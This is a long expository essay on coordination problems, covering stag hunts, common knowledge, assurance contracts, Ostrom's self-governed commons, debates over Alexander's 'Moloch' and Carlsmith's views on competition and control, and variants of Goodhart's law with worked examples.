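Suppose that *n* people can each join a project or stay out. Joining pays 2 if all *n* join and 0 otherwise, while staying out always pays 1. If each of the others joins independently with probability *q*, they all join with probability *q*^(*n* − 1). Joining then pays 2*q*^(*n* − 1) on average, which is more than 1 only if

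*q*^(*n* − 1) > 1/2

| Number of players | How likely each other player must be to join |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 84.1% |
| 10 | 92.6% |
| 50 | 98.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.93% |

So ten people can all want the project, each think every other member is 90% likely to join, and still be right to stay out, because the chance that all nine others join is only 39%. A project is much easier to start if it can succeed without a few members. If eight of the ten are enough, joining is worthwhile once each of the others is about 71% likely to join.

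Even when joining is better for everyone, I should join if you will and you should join if I will, which doesn't settle whether either of us should. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten once made it a principle of rational choice that players will choose the outcome that is better for everyone. But as *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* points out, the principle describes what players do without giving them a reason to do it.

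Some members also have more to lose than others. *The Schelling Choice is “Rabbit”, not “Stag”*, a LessWrong post, quotes Duncan Sabien's example of five hunters who share whatever they catch. Each hunter gives up 5 to hunt stag, which brings in 50 if all five take part. A hunter who goes after rabbit gives up 1 and catches one worth 3. Each therefore gains 5 if they all hunt stag and 2 if they all hunt rabbit. If one quietly goes after a rabbit, the stag escapes, and each of the other four gives up 5 and gets a fifth of the rabbit, worth 0.6.

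On average, hunting stag is worthwhile if each of the others is more than 82% likely to stick to the plan. But Elliott has reserves of only 5, and a failed hunt would leave 0.6, too little to go out again even for rabbit. Alexis, who has 15, could still hunt after a failure and gets annoyed at Elliott's caution.

### Why private agreement is not enough

Suppose all ten members privately decide that the project is a good idea. Each still has to guess what the others think. If an organiser told each of them in private that everyone agrees, none of them would know whether the others had heard the same thing. A member who suspects that the others are still in doubt should expect them to stay out, and so should stay out too.

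Common knowledge would remove the doubt, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, use the old example of two army divisions that will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks. In the usual telling, the generals communicate by messengers whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes an attack at dawn but will not move without a reply. The second replies but wants confirmation that the reply arrived. However many messengers get through, the general who sent the last one cannot tell whether it arrived.

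People still manage to coordinate because a public event establishes the whole chain of knowledge about what others know. Two neighbours who watch a car crash together know at once that they both know about it. Residents who each watch a vandal through their curtains may all know about the vandalism, but none of them knows who else saw it.

In one study, De Freitas and colleagues showed people videos of two characters who saw an event, and asked whether a belief with eighteen layers of "she knows that he knows" would be justified. 89.5% of participants said yes when the characters had seen the event together, and 17.5% still said yes when each had seen it in secret, though the right answer was then no. Someone who makes that mistake in real life may join a project that nobody else is ready for.

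Whether people coordinate also depends on how much they know about each other's knowledge. In the experiment behind *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, participants played a baker deciding whether to make hot dog buns, which made sense only if the butcher made hot dogs. The butcher did so only when the price was high enough. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, only about 10% of bakers made buns when a messenger told them the price but didn't tell the butcher. Just under half did when the messenger told the butcher too, even though the butcher didn't know everything the baker knew. De Freitas and colleagues report that people are far more willing to coordinate after a public announcement than after such messages.

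People can usually coordinate without being completely certain about each other. *Beyond unison*, a paper on joint music-making, cites formal work showing that people can sustain roughly the same equilibria as they could with certainty if everyone is almost sure of something, almost sure that everyone else is almost sure, and so on. A public announcement also links people's decisions. If fifty people will either all follow it or all ignore it, each needs to be only 50% confident that it will work. If they decided independently, each would need to be 98.6% confident in every other person.

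### Yudkowsky's account of stuck systems

An announcement helps less when the people who would have to move have different jobs and incentives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, discusses such cases in "Moloch's Toolbox", a chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He blames decision-makers who gain little from a better result, information people have no way to trust, and bad equilibria that no single party can leave.

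Yudkowsky's main example is intravenous nutrition for babies who cannot digest food. For decades the fat in the American formula came from soybean oil, and many of these babies suffered liver damage. In a trial he cites of babies whose livers were already damaged, four of the 42 given fish oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 18 of the 49 given soybean oil. Yet in 2012 only one hospital in the United States could provide the fish-oil formula, and selling it across state lines was illegal.

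A large study might have settled the matter, but it would have benefited babies more than the scientists who ran it, because scientists get most of their credit for discoveries and little for confirming them. Hospitals also had little reason to act. Most do not publish patient outcomes, so a hospital that saved more babies would not have attracted more parents.

People who knew about the problem could have raised the alarm, but the public hears many alarms and cannot check them all. Yudkowsky compares this to the used car market. If a sound car is worth $10,000 but buyers who fear a hidden fault offer only $8,000, some honest sellers withdraw. The remaining cars are worse on average, so buyers become even more suspicious.

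Science could reward confirmation more, but journals, universities and researchers would have to change together, as in a stag hunt where each player has a different role. Universities hire people who publish in prestigious journals, so researchers send those journals their best work, which keeps them prestigious. A journal that insisted on confirmed results would lose papers to its rivals. A university that ignored prestige would get weaker applicants, and a young researcher who ignored it might not get a job.

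The example fits this account less neatly than Yudkowsky suggests. European scientists publish in the same journals and compete for jobs in much the same way, yet European regulators had already approved the fish oil. So the journals alone cannot explain the American delay, and drug regulation looks like the more direct cause. Yudkowsky replies that regulation is stuck too, because American voters choose between the two leading candidates to avoid wasting their votes, and candidates avoid subjects that journalists do not consider serious. But the theory becomes hard to test if each stuck system can always be explained by another. The American regulator approved the fish oil in 2018, without any reform of journals or elections.

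Someone may also profit from a bad equilibrium. The owners of prestigious journals can charge high prices because an author who leaves alone loses out. Authors would be better off if they all switched, but the owners would lose from the switch and are likely to resist it.

### Are most dilemmas really stag hunts?

A "Schelling choice", named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is the option people pick when they cannot consult each other, because they expect the others to pick it too. *The Schelling Choice is “Rabbit”, not “Stag”* argues that this is normally the safe option. Its author used to see people who did not help with a worthwhile project as defectors, and resented them for it. The post concludes that they were hunting rabbit, which is reasonable when nobody has put in the effort to create common knowledge.

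A commenter objects that if "defect" sounds too harsh, the author should change the word, not the game. That seems right, because the game depends on whether people would still hold back if they were sure that everyone else would join. If they would, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever word is used for holding back.

Demski (2020), in *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, makes a broader claim. People who seem to be in a prisoner's dilemma usually meet again, have reputations, can sign contracts or know how the others think, and any of these can make cooperation an equilibrium. Repetition shows how. Suppose two players use the standard payoffs, and after each round there is a 90% chance of another, so that they play ten rounds on average. A reciprocator cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Row's expected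 totals are:

| | Partner reciprocates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row reciprocates** | 10 | −1 |
| **Row always defects** | 2 | 0 |

This is an easy stag hunt. Reciprocating is the better choice if the partner is more than 11% likely to do the same, because a player whose partner doesn't reciprocate loses out in only one round.

In Demski's view, repeating the game creates too many equilibria. Alice might cooperate two-thirds of the time, demand that Bob always cooperate, and threaten to defect forever if he does not. She would average 1⅓ a round and Bob only ⅓, which is still more than the 0 he would get if they both defected. If Bob makes the same demand of Alice, they may end up defecting forever even though both want to cooperate.

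Demski illustrates the problem with two friends choosing a pub. Meeting at one pub is worth 20 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and meeting at the other is worth 10 to Alice and 20 to Bob. If they go to different pubs, neither gets more than 2. Both want to meet, but they disagree about where. Demski concludes that most collective action problems are bargaining problems. The mackerel states' yearly quarrel over shares fits this description well.

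One reader tested the claim on five standard examples of the prisoner's dilemma. Climate talks, personal relationships and the nuclear arms race looked like the pub game. Doping in sport did not, but the reader counted it because setting up an anti-doping authority involves the same kind of bargaining. Advertising remained a prisoner's dilemma, partly because the law limits what rival firms can say to each other. The reader therefore counted four of the five examples in the claim's favour, but this is one person's judgement, and counting doping was generous.

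The stag hunt may fit small groups best. *Defining and Starting to Scale Cooperation* recommends abandoning the model once groups become too large. Few large projects would succeed if a single absence could ruin them.

### Assurance contracts

In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) imagines a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. A resident who helps along with everyone else gains 900, but one who helps alone loses 100. One who stays at home while the others build gains 950. Residents therefore have reason to stay at home, both to avoid wasting their effort and to get the dike without helping.

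An assurance contract prevents the wasted effort, because the mayor asks for volunteers and starts work only if enough come forward to finish the dike. Volunteers can no longer lose 100, but they still do better if others build the dike without them. If the mayor requires every resident to volunteer, the temptation to leave the work to others also disappears, because one refusal stops the project. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use the same idea when they take backers' money only if a project reaches its target.

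Under the contract, each player in the *n*-player stag hunt would sign a promise to join, but nobody would have to act until everyone had signed. Signing would pay 2 if everyone signed and 1 otherwise, so nobody could lose by signing. But players who expected others not to sign would also lose nothing by not signing. Tabarrok points out that if signing has even a small cost, this expectation becomes self-fulfilling. At a cost of 0.01, signing is worthwhile in a group of ten only if each of the others is more than 60% likely to sign. In a group of fifty, the threshold is 91%, so large groups are still hard to organise, although the contract helps.

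### Paying people when the project fails

Tabarrok's remedy is the dominant assurance contract, which pays signers a bonus if the project fails. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a good that is worth $100 to each of ten people and costs each of them $80. Suppose all ten must sign, and the organiser promises signers $5 each if anyone refuses. A person who refuses gains nothing, while a person who signs gains $20 if the other nine sign and $5 if any of them refuses. Signing is better in both cases, so all ten sign and the organiser never pays the bonus.

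The organiser has to know how much people value the good. If it were worth only $70 to each person, nine could sign for the bonus and the tenth refuse, costing the organiser $45. Requiring fewer signatures protects against a single refusal but brings back the temptation to let others pay. When people's valuations are private and equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, Tabarrok finds that the organiser's most profitable contract succeeds only about half the time in a large group. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts probably can't raise much money, because it is hard to find many people who certainly value a good above some minimum.

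Offering a bonus is expensive for an organiser whose project is likely to fail, so strangers can believe it as a sign of confidence. *Signaling Quality* reports experimental support for this, which makes bonuses a partial answer to Yudkowsky's problem of information that nobody can trust.

A first laboratory test, *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (2017), found that people broadly respond to bonuses as predicted. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) then tested them in conditions closer to real crowdfunding. Groups of ten students had two minutes to fund projects that cost 300 experimental dollars each. A project was worth between 20 and 100 to each student and more than 300 to the group as a whole. Everyone could see the pledges as they came in, and students who pledged nothing still benefited if the project succeeded.

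| What pledgers got if the project failed | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Their money back | 43.5% | 86 |
| Their money back plus 20% | 60.5% | 29 |
| Their money back, plus 20% on pledges from the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

Both bonuses clearly helped, though the difference between them could be due to chance. At least a third of worthwhile projects still failed. Many students waited for others to contribute the rest, and sometimes they all waited too long. The success rate fell by about one percentage point a round. Cason and colleagues calculate that bonuses can still pay for themselves, because the extra successes bring in more than the failures cost. However, the participants were students playing for about $26 each, and in 2021 Tabarrok was still looking for a crowdfunding site that would run a field trial (*Better Crowdfunding*, Marginal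 Revolution).

### Binding rules

A government can change the payoffs directly. *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018) describes how changes in the ranking of outcomes can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt and then into a game with no conflict. Take the standard payoffs and suppose that a court imposes a fine of 1.5 on anyone who defects against a cooperator. Exploiting a cooperator now yields 0.5 instead of 2, which is less than the 1 from cooperating. But if both players defect, neither is fined, and each still prefers the 0 from defecting to the −1 from cooperating alone. The game is now a stag hunt, so the players may stay in the bad equilibrium. If the court also fines each player 1.5 when both defect, cooperating becomes the best choice whatever the other player does.

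In a pure coordination problem, a rule may need hardly any punishment, because its main purpose is to tell everyone when to switch. Sweden changed from driving on the left to driving on the right in September 1967, and once the day came, no driver wanted to be the only one still on the left. But Swedes had voted heavily against the change in a referendum twelve years earlier, so an authority that can move everyone at once can also move them to an outcome they did not choose.

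### Committing in sequence

Where nobody can impose a rule, people can commit publicly, one after another. In a stag hunt with fifty players, the last player sees that the other 49 have joined and gains by joining too. The player before can predict this, and so on back to the first, so if the players trust one another's reasoning, they will all join. The first player still takes a risk. If each of the others has a 1% chance of making a mistake, joining first yields 1.22 on average, but with a 2% chance it yields only 0.74, less than staying out. The risk shrinks as people join, and after forty have joined, the next player depends on only nine others, like a member of a group of ten.

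Benjamin Franklin advised fundraisers to begin with people who were sure to give, then show the list of donors to the undecided. In the experiment by Cason and colleagues, among projects without a bonus, those that succeeded had raised 209 of the 300 by half-time, while those that failed had raised 129. Early pledges should make no difference to purely self-interested players, because the organiser returns them if the project fails. Cason and colleagues therefore think people read early pledges as a sign of whether others will cooperate. The early bonus raised the half-time total to 234, and students kept pledging after it expired. But no version of the experiment hid the early pledges, so we can't tell how much difference seeing them made.

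Groups can also split large commitments into small ones. The reader who checked Demski's five examples suggests that countries could cut their arsenals or emissions a little, check that the others have done the same, and then cut again. If a country would lose 1 by cooperating alone, dividing the agreement into ten equal steps limits its loss to 0.1 before it finds out that the others have stopped.

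## What holds destructive competition back

Someone has to design contracts and binding rules, but much cooperation survives without a designer. Defectors always take over in the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma, but only because individuals in the model meet at random and remember nothing.

### Cooperators who meet each other

Keep the standard payoffs (*c* = 1 and *b* = 2) and let strategies with higher payoffs spread as before. But suppose that each individual meets its own type with probability *r*, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Biologists call *r* the assortment. If a share *x* of the population cooperates, a cooperator's partner also cooperates with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*x*, while a defector's partner cooperates with probability (1 − *r*)*x*. The average payoffs are

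cooperator: *b*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*x*) − *c*

defector: *b*(1 − *r*)*x*

The terms containing *x* cancel when we subtract, which leaves cooperators ahead by *br* − *c*. Cooperation therefore spreads if

*r* > *c*/*b*

With the standard payoffs the threshold is one half. The biologist W. D. Hamilton published the same condition in 1964 for animals that help their relatives, where *r* measures how closely the two animals are related. For full siblings *r* is one half, so at these payoffs helping a sibling only breaks even.

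If *r* is 0.6, cooperators' average payoff is 0.2 higher than defectors', and they grow from 1% of the population to 99% in 46 units of time. If *r* is 0.4, their payoff is 0.2 lower. Cooperation still disappears, but its fall from 99% to 1% takes 46 units of time, compared with 9.2 when individuals meet at random.

The benefit *b* also matters now, because cooperators receive more help than defectors. If help is worth a hundred times what the helper gives up, assortment just above 1% is enough.

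### Partners who meet again

Memory has a similar effect. Suppose that after each round the same two players meet again with probability *w*, so that they play 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. In a population of reciprocators, who copy their partner's last move, everyone earns *b* − *c* a round. A lone defector gets *b* in the first round and nothing afterwards. Reciprocators do better than the defector if

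(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* and simplifying gives

*w* > *c*/*b*

So reciprocators can keep defectors out if the chance of another round is above one half.

Displacing established defectors is harder, because a reciprocator loses 1 to each of them before it stops cooperating. If players are paired at random, reciprocators spread only once their share of the population exceeds *c*(1 − *w*)/(*w*(*b* − *c*)).

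| Chance of another round | Share of reciprocators needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 99% | 1% |

A little assortment helps reciprocators get started. If the chance of another round is 90%, a few reciprocators in a population of defectors can spread once assortment, *r*, is above 9%, compared with 50% for unconditional cooperators. But reciprocators handle mistakes badly. When two of them are paired and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting in retaliation, and each averages 0.5 a round instead of 1.

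In both models the fitter strategy still wins, as Alexander assumes, but cooperation is the fitter strategy, so competition does not have to destroy it. The results depend on people being able to choose their partners or expecting to meet them again, and either condition may cease to hold.

### Commons that users govern themselves

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied whether people who share a resource ruin it. In Garrett Hardin's account, herders add cows to a common pasture until the grass is gone. Ostrom objected that herders can meet to change the rules, unlike the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, whom the police deliberately keep apart.

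Ostrom's team screened more than 500 case studies and found enough detail to compare 47 irrigation systems and 44 groups of coastal fishers. No government managed any of the fishing groups, yet 33 of them had informal rules about who could fish where and how. Of the 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran, 18 performed well, a better record than the government-run systems had. Researchers in Nepal found the same pattern in a set of cases that grew to 229. The farmer-run systems there were in better repair, produced more rice and delivered more water to the fields at the far end of the canals, after allowing for environmental differences.

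Ostrom had hoped to find the particular rules that led to success, but the team recorded 27 different rules about who may use a resource and 112 about how to share it, and what worked in one place often failed in another. She looked instead for broader conditions that long-lived systems met and failed ones did not. In their revised form, they are:

- Users know who may use the resource and where it ends.
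- The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more also contribute more.
- Most of the people affected can take part in changing the rules.
- Users, or monitors who answer to them, check both the resource and one another.
- Penalties start very low and rise for repeat offenders.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules.
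- Where the resource is part of a larger system, local bodies work within larger ones.

Several of these conditions make the two models more realistic. Boundaries keep out strangers whom the users will never meet again, and monitoring lets reciprocators see who has defected. Low first penalties prevent an accident from starting a feud. Ostrom's team found no group that sustained cooperation by threatening to end it permanently after one violation, although many theorists had proposed that this could work.

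Laboratory experiments suggest that talking also helps. Ostrom and two colleagues gave groups of eight people tokens to invest in a shared resource. The group did best if it invested 36 tokens in total, while the Nash equilibrium was 64, and people who couldn't communicate invested even more. When they could talk face to face, they did much better, although their promises weren't binding. Groups that could fine one another but couldn't talk wasted much of the gain on fines. Groups that discussed the problem and chose their own system of fines got the best results, 90% of what was possible.

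In 2009, Michael Cox and two co-authors reviewed more than 100 later studies of Ostrom's conditions, and about two-thirds of the studies supported them. *Explaining success and failures in the commons*, a 2016 synthesis by Baggio and colleagues, suggests that some conditions matter more than others. Monitoring is more important for resources that stay in place, like forests or the water in an irrigation system, than for mobile ones like tuna. Rules that fit local circumstances, and a fair balance between what people put in and take out, matter for both kinds of resource.

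Ostrom also recorded failures. Her 1990 chapter *Analyzing institutional failures and fragilities* contrasts the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who agreed on rules, with those of nearby Bodrum and the Bay of Izmir, who did not. Both of the fisheries without rules were so overcrowded that they left little or no profit. In San Bernardino County, California, groundwater users went to court and set up a special district, but continued to pump out too much water. Similar arrangements had worked in neighbouring basins, but here they had to cover a whole region.

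Even successful groups may depend on force against outsiders. A reader's comment on the blog Nintil gives the example of Port Lameron Harbour in Nova Scotia, where fishers claim eleven miles of coast and defend it.

It is also unclear how far Ostrom's findings extend to larger conflicts. A study of 152 forests found that recovery was more likely in small or medium-sized forests with little commercial value and strong local enforcement. Ostrom and her colleagues accepted that strangers who cannot communicate behave much as the pessimistic theory predicts. The mackerel states can communicate, and ICES monitors the stock, but they have not agreed on shares or penalties for taking too much. Most of the competitions that worry Alexander are more like the mackerel fishery than a Nepalese canal.

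### How fierce is real competition?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, goes back through Alexander's fourteen examples and finds that life has mostly turned out better than they suggest. Dollar auctions are rare, local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike, and scientists are working together to expose bad statistics. (One item has aged. Mowshowitz pointed out that America's allies were spending too little on defence for its liking, but in 2025 NATO's members agreed to raise their spending sharply.)

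His next post, *Perfect Competition*, argues that Alexander's readers despair too easily. Under perfect competition, many firms sell identical products to fully informed buyers, and anyone can enter or leave the market freely. The price falls to the cost of producing one more unit, so a firm that spends money on anything else goes out of business. Mowshowitz agrees that a world run entirely this way would lose everything people value. Since much of it remains, he concludes that competition must be imperfect. Expecting perfect competition can do damage, because people who think they will eventually have to give something up may give it up now.

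Competition can also be worse for firms than perfect competition if they cannot easily leave the market. Mowshowitz's examples are ride-hailing and, at times, airlines. Companies pay to enter such a market because they hope to dominate it later, and when too many do this, none of them can break even.

The survival of value today only partly answers Alexander, because he also thinks that competition is still imperfect and expects it to become more perfect. Mowshowitz has a stronger argument about what happens when competition becomes extreme. He argues that people with nothing to spare stop raising children, maintaining infrastructure and defending norms, until their society meets a shock it cannot survive and the process starts again. If he is right, the worst traps destroy themselves, though repeated collapse is also a bad outcome. He grants that shocks might stop in a static, technologically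 advanced future, and that his argument does not cover a very powerful AI.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, Nintil's reply to Alexander, focuses on motives. It argues that Alexander treats people as 100% selfish, and that lowering this to 95% would be enough to change the conclusion.

If a person values a benefit to somebody else at a fraction *a* of the same benefit to themselves, helping in the donation game is worthwhile when *ab* > *c*. If the benefit is twice the cost, *a* must be above one half, the same threshold as for assortment and reciprocity. A person who is 95% selfish, with an *a* of 5%, would help only if the benefit were more than twenty times the cost. A fish farmer who installs a filter loses 299 a month and gives 1 to each of 999 other farmers, so *a* would have to be about 30% for the filter to be worthwhile.

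A 5% concern for others is therefore far too little to make people install filters on their own. It may be enough to get them to do less demanding things, like attending a meeting or reporting a cheat. Nintil's solution for the lake is an assurance contract enforced by a court, so it does not rely on altruism alone.

There is some evidence that concern for others affects how people treat a real commons. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt ran an experiment with fishers on a Brazilian lake that was open to everyone. In the first round, 87% of them contributed to a shared fund. Those who contributed more also fished with nets that had larger holes, which let young fish escape.

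Trust might also help the country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks. Nintil imagines a citizen admitting over dinner that the rules are absurd. The family agrees and nobody wants to kill a relative, so the idea spreads through private conversations until the system collapses. The reader who mentioned Port Lameron rejects this reasoning, which assumes that nobody will betray the speaker. Even if each conversation is 99% safe, the chance that a hundred will all be safe is only 37%. Close families may well get through the first few safely, but a movement large enough to end the system needs many more.

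### Does failure to coordinate need an explanation?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo asks why anyone should expect coordination. In his reply to Alexander, written as a dialogue, one speaker blames the lack of technology on Mot, the Canaanite god of death. Because of Mot, the speaker says, people die of diseases that medicine cannot yet cure, and nobody has built a space elevator. The other speaker objects that no single force is holding technology back, because inventing things is difficult and not having them is normal. The first speaker agrees, and says that coordination is also difficult and normally absent, with no single force such as Moloch holding it back.

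On this view, people need to invent ways of coordinating, just as they had to invent the steam engine. The limited liability company was one such invention, and ideas like free speech once seemed just as strange. Even a good idea takes much practical work, such as winning people's trust and settling the details of an agreement. It also needs protection from misuse, since both fascist and communist rulers came to power by praising cooperation. Ngo accepts Moloch as a rallying cry, but not as an explanation of why the world is as it is.

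This seems right about many of Alexander's examples. Scientists who have never agreed on better methods are like people who have never invented the wheel. But the comparison with technology works less well for the rats. They already had art, and lost it because the rats that gave it up left more offspring. The replicator equation describes the process that removes something valuable in cases like this, and no similar process removes wheels from a society that has them.

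A commenter on the dialogue makes a different objection, that coordination failures come before technological ones, because a society's institutions influence what its inventors work on. This is a reason to give coordination special attention, but it does not mean that all coordination failures have a single cause.

Ngo also thinks Moloch seems more convincing than it should because Alexander equates coordination with central control. If central control is the only alternative to a trap, anything less looks like partial defeat. Ostrom's early research on American police found that the best arrangement was central for some tasks and local for others. Her team found no large, centralised department that outperformed smaller departments in similar neighbourhoods, but metropolitan areas did better when a few providers handled shared services like radio communication and crime laboratories.

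### Is present abundance temporary?

All these replies rely on the world as it is now, and Alexander answers that we live in unusual times. He borrows Robin Hanson's phrase "dream time" for a period so rich that people can keep habits that do not help them compete.

Scarcity may not return. One critic of Mowshowitz's posts points out that wages fall to subsistence level only if people have more children when they earn more. For the past two centuries, higher incomes have generally led to fewer children. But the critic adds that cultures with more children could eventually dominate. A culture that starts at 1% of the population and grows 1.5 percentage points a year faster than everyone else would reach half the population in about 300 years if all its children stayed in it, though Alexander notes that many people leave such groups.

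Nintil concedes the argument is much stronger for the far future. If minds running as software could copy themselves at will, population would no longer depend on how many children people want. Nintil considers this and a badly designed superintelligence unsolved problems, and believes Alexander makes present-day troubles look worse by combining them with these future problems.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates the problems differently in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025). In some competitions, like an arms race, everyone ends up worse off than they could have been. All the competitors would prefer to stop, so they have a reason to coordinate, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help them coordinate. In other competitions, people with good values may lose because their values put them at a disadvantage.

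Good values are not obviously a disadvantage in competition. Someone who wants to help people can gather money and power in the same way as someone who wants to make paperclips, and the two need to differ only in how they eventually use them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. Carlsmith doubts that it always holds. His main example is a competitor he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and consume. A locust might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would fall behind. Good people may also be at a disadvantage if they refuse to lie or have to spend resources on protecting fragile human bodies.

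Reciprocity and contracts offer little help against such a competitor, since it likes the outcome that everyone else wants to avoid. This is the strongest version of Alexander's argument, but it depends on facts that nobody knows yet, including whether attack or defence would be easier in space. If defence is easier, slower competitors could keep whatever they reached first. Carlsmith also suggests that a world of locusts might have some value, because they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might therefore be conscious.

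Hanson is much calmer about the prospect in *Earth: A Status Report*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He accepts that his descendants will go on competing, partly by cooperating, and that evolution will change their values as needed. Whether this is a disaster depends on how much people mind their descendants having different values, and none of the models can settle that.

### The wish for a gardener

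Alexander wants to end the competition by giving control to a superintelligence with human values. Carlsmith (2024), in *When "yang" goes wrong*, shares much of the worry about AI but is uneasy about this solution. He uses "yang" for the urge to control and "yin" for the willingness to let things be. Alexander describes politics as a trade-off in which central control risks a dictator like Stalin and freedom risks destructive competition. Carlsmith observes that Alexander has chosen control by the end of his essay.

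Carlsmith points out that the gardener closely resembles what Alexander fears. People fear an AI that seizes the universe to fill it with paperclips, and the proposed remedy is an AI that seizes it for a better purpose. If the only difference is whose values win, seizing power is no longer wrong in itself. Yet people have good historical reasons to distrust anyone who seeks that much power, including those who mean well. Political traditions such as individual rights and checks and balances developed partly in response to such people.

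Carlsmith still accepts some control. He thinks it should be illegal to make biological weapons in a basement, and that if the same reasoning applies to AI, governments should act on it. In the later talk, he says that the best futures would probably require some limits on competition, at least against locusts. But trying to impose such limits could lead to tyranny, or to a stagnant world in which those in charge suppress every rival, like a medieval guild.

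Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) argues that no single agent or system of values could determine the whole future, or even stay coherent within a limited area. If this is right, trying to install a gardener could bring the dangers of concentrated power without ending the competition.

A narrower approach would allow a wide variety of values and prohibit only the few that would crowd out the rest. A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested this, and Carlsmith agreed that it would help if only a small range of values had such an advantage. A powerful authority would still have to find and stop every agent with the prohibited values, but it would not need to decide how everyone else should live.

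## Goodhart's law: how measures fail when they become targets

Any authority that limits competition has to check whether its rules work, and it usually does so with numbers such as fish catches, exam results or emissions. Goodhart's law describes how such numbers fail. Goodhart originally wrote, in 1975, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly observed that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), Campbell probably had the idea first.

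One of Manheim's examples shows both Goodhart's effect and Campbell's. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and starts giving marks for asking questions. Students then ask questions to get marks, so the number of questions no longer indicates who is learning, which is the effect Goodhart described. The pointless questions also take up class time, so everyone learns less, as Campbell's law predicts.

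Most people now quote a later version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is catchier than the original but too strong, because many measures still work as targets. Recent mathematical work has begun to show which ones fail.

### Four variants

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms. They imagine a regulator who wants a high value of some goal G but can observe only a proxy M. The regulator accepts everything that scores above a cut-off on M.

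In the regressional variant, M equals G plus random noise. Anything with a very high M probably has both a high G and a large positive noise term. Height, for example, is correlated with skill at basketball, but the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest few people. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental variant, because no inexact measure can avoid it.

In the extremal variant, a high cut-off leads to conditions in which the relationship between M and G no longer holds. In one version, a change of regime, G = M + x when M is at most a, but G = M + y when M is above a. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, in which case the strongest recorded winds do more damage than expected from the readings.

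In the other version, the model was always too simple. Suppose that fertiliser raises a crop's yield by M − M²/20, where M is the amount used. A farmer who has tried amounts up to 2 has seen gains of up to 1.8, which lie almost on a straight line. If the farmer extends the line and uses 20, the gain is zero. The best amount is 10, which gives a gain of 5.

The causal variant arises when the regulator intervenes instead of just selecting. M and G may be correlated because some factor X influences both. If the regulator then sets M directly, G does not change, as when a teacher raises students' marks without teaching them anything. The regulator can cause this failure even if it understands the system perfectly. For example, a company that builds windmills where the wind is strongest may build so many that they slow the wind.

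The adversarial variant requires a second agent with a different goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator's measure is G + X, where G is the regulator's goal and X is irrelevant to it. The other agent knows this and selects first, using its own goal multiplied by X. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by an interview score that adds ability and charm, and a recruitment agency wants its own clients hired. The agency puts forward charming clients and charmless outsiders. Its list looks fair because it contains as many outsiders as clients, but the employer then rejects the outsiders for their low scores.

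The regulator can also create an adversary by paying the other agent according to M, which in effect adds M to that agent's goal. In the usual example, a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill for the reward.

These variants often occur together. For example, a skipper who under-reports a catch is an adversary, but the method is causal because it changes M without changing G.

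### The best of a hundred candidates

The effect of noise is easy to calculate. Suppose a foundation wants to fund the best of 100 research projects. The projects' true values follow a standard normal distribution, and each project's score is its true value plus independent noise with the same variance.

The variance of the scores is then 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Value and noise have equal variance, so each accounts for half of any score on average. The winning project is therefore worth only 1.77 on average.

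| Number of candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Value of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The gap between the winner's score and its value grows with the number of candidates, but so does the winner's value. The foundation does far better than it would by choosing at random, which would give an average value of zero. It can also avoid disappointment by halving every score. So the regressional variant on its own makes people expect too much, but it doesn't make selection harmful.

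A more accurate measure can help as much as a far wider search. If the foundation halves the standard deviation of the noise, the best-scoring of 100 projects is worth 2.24 on average, almost as much as the best-scoring of 1,000 with the original noise.

### One initiative and many judges

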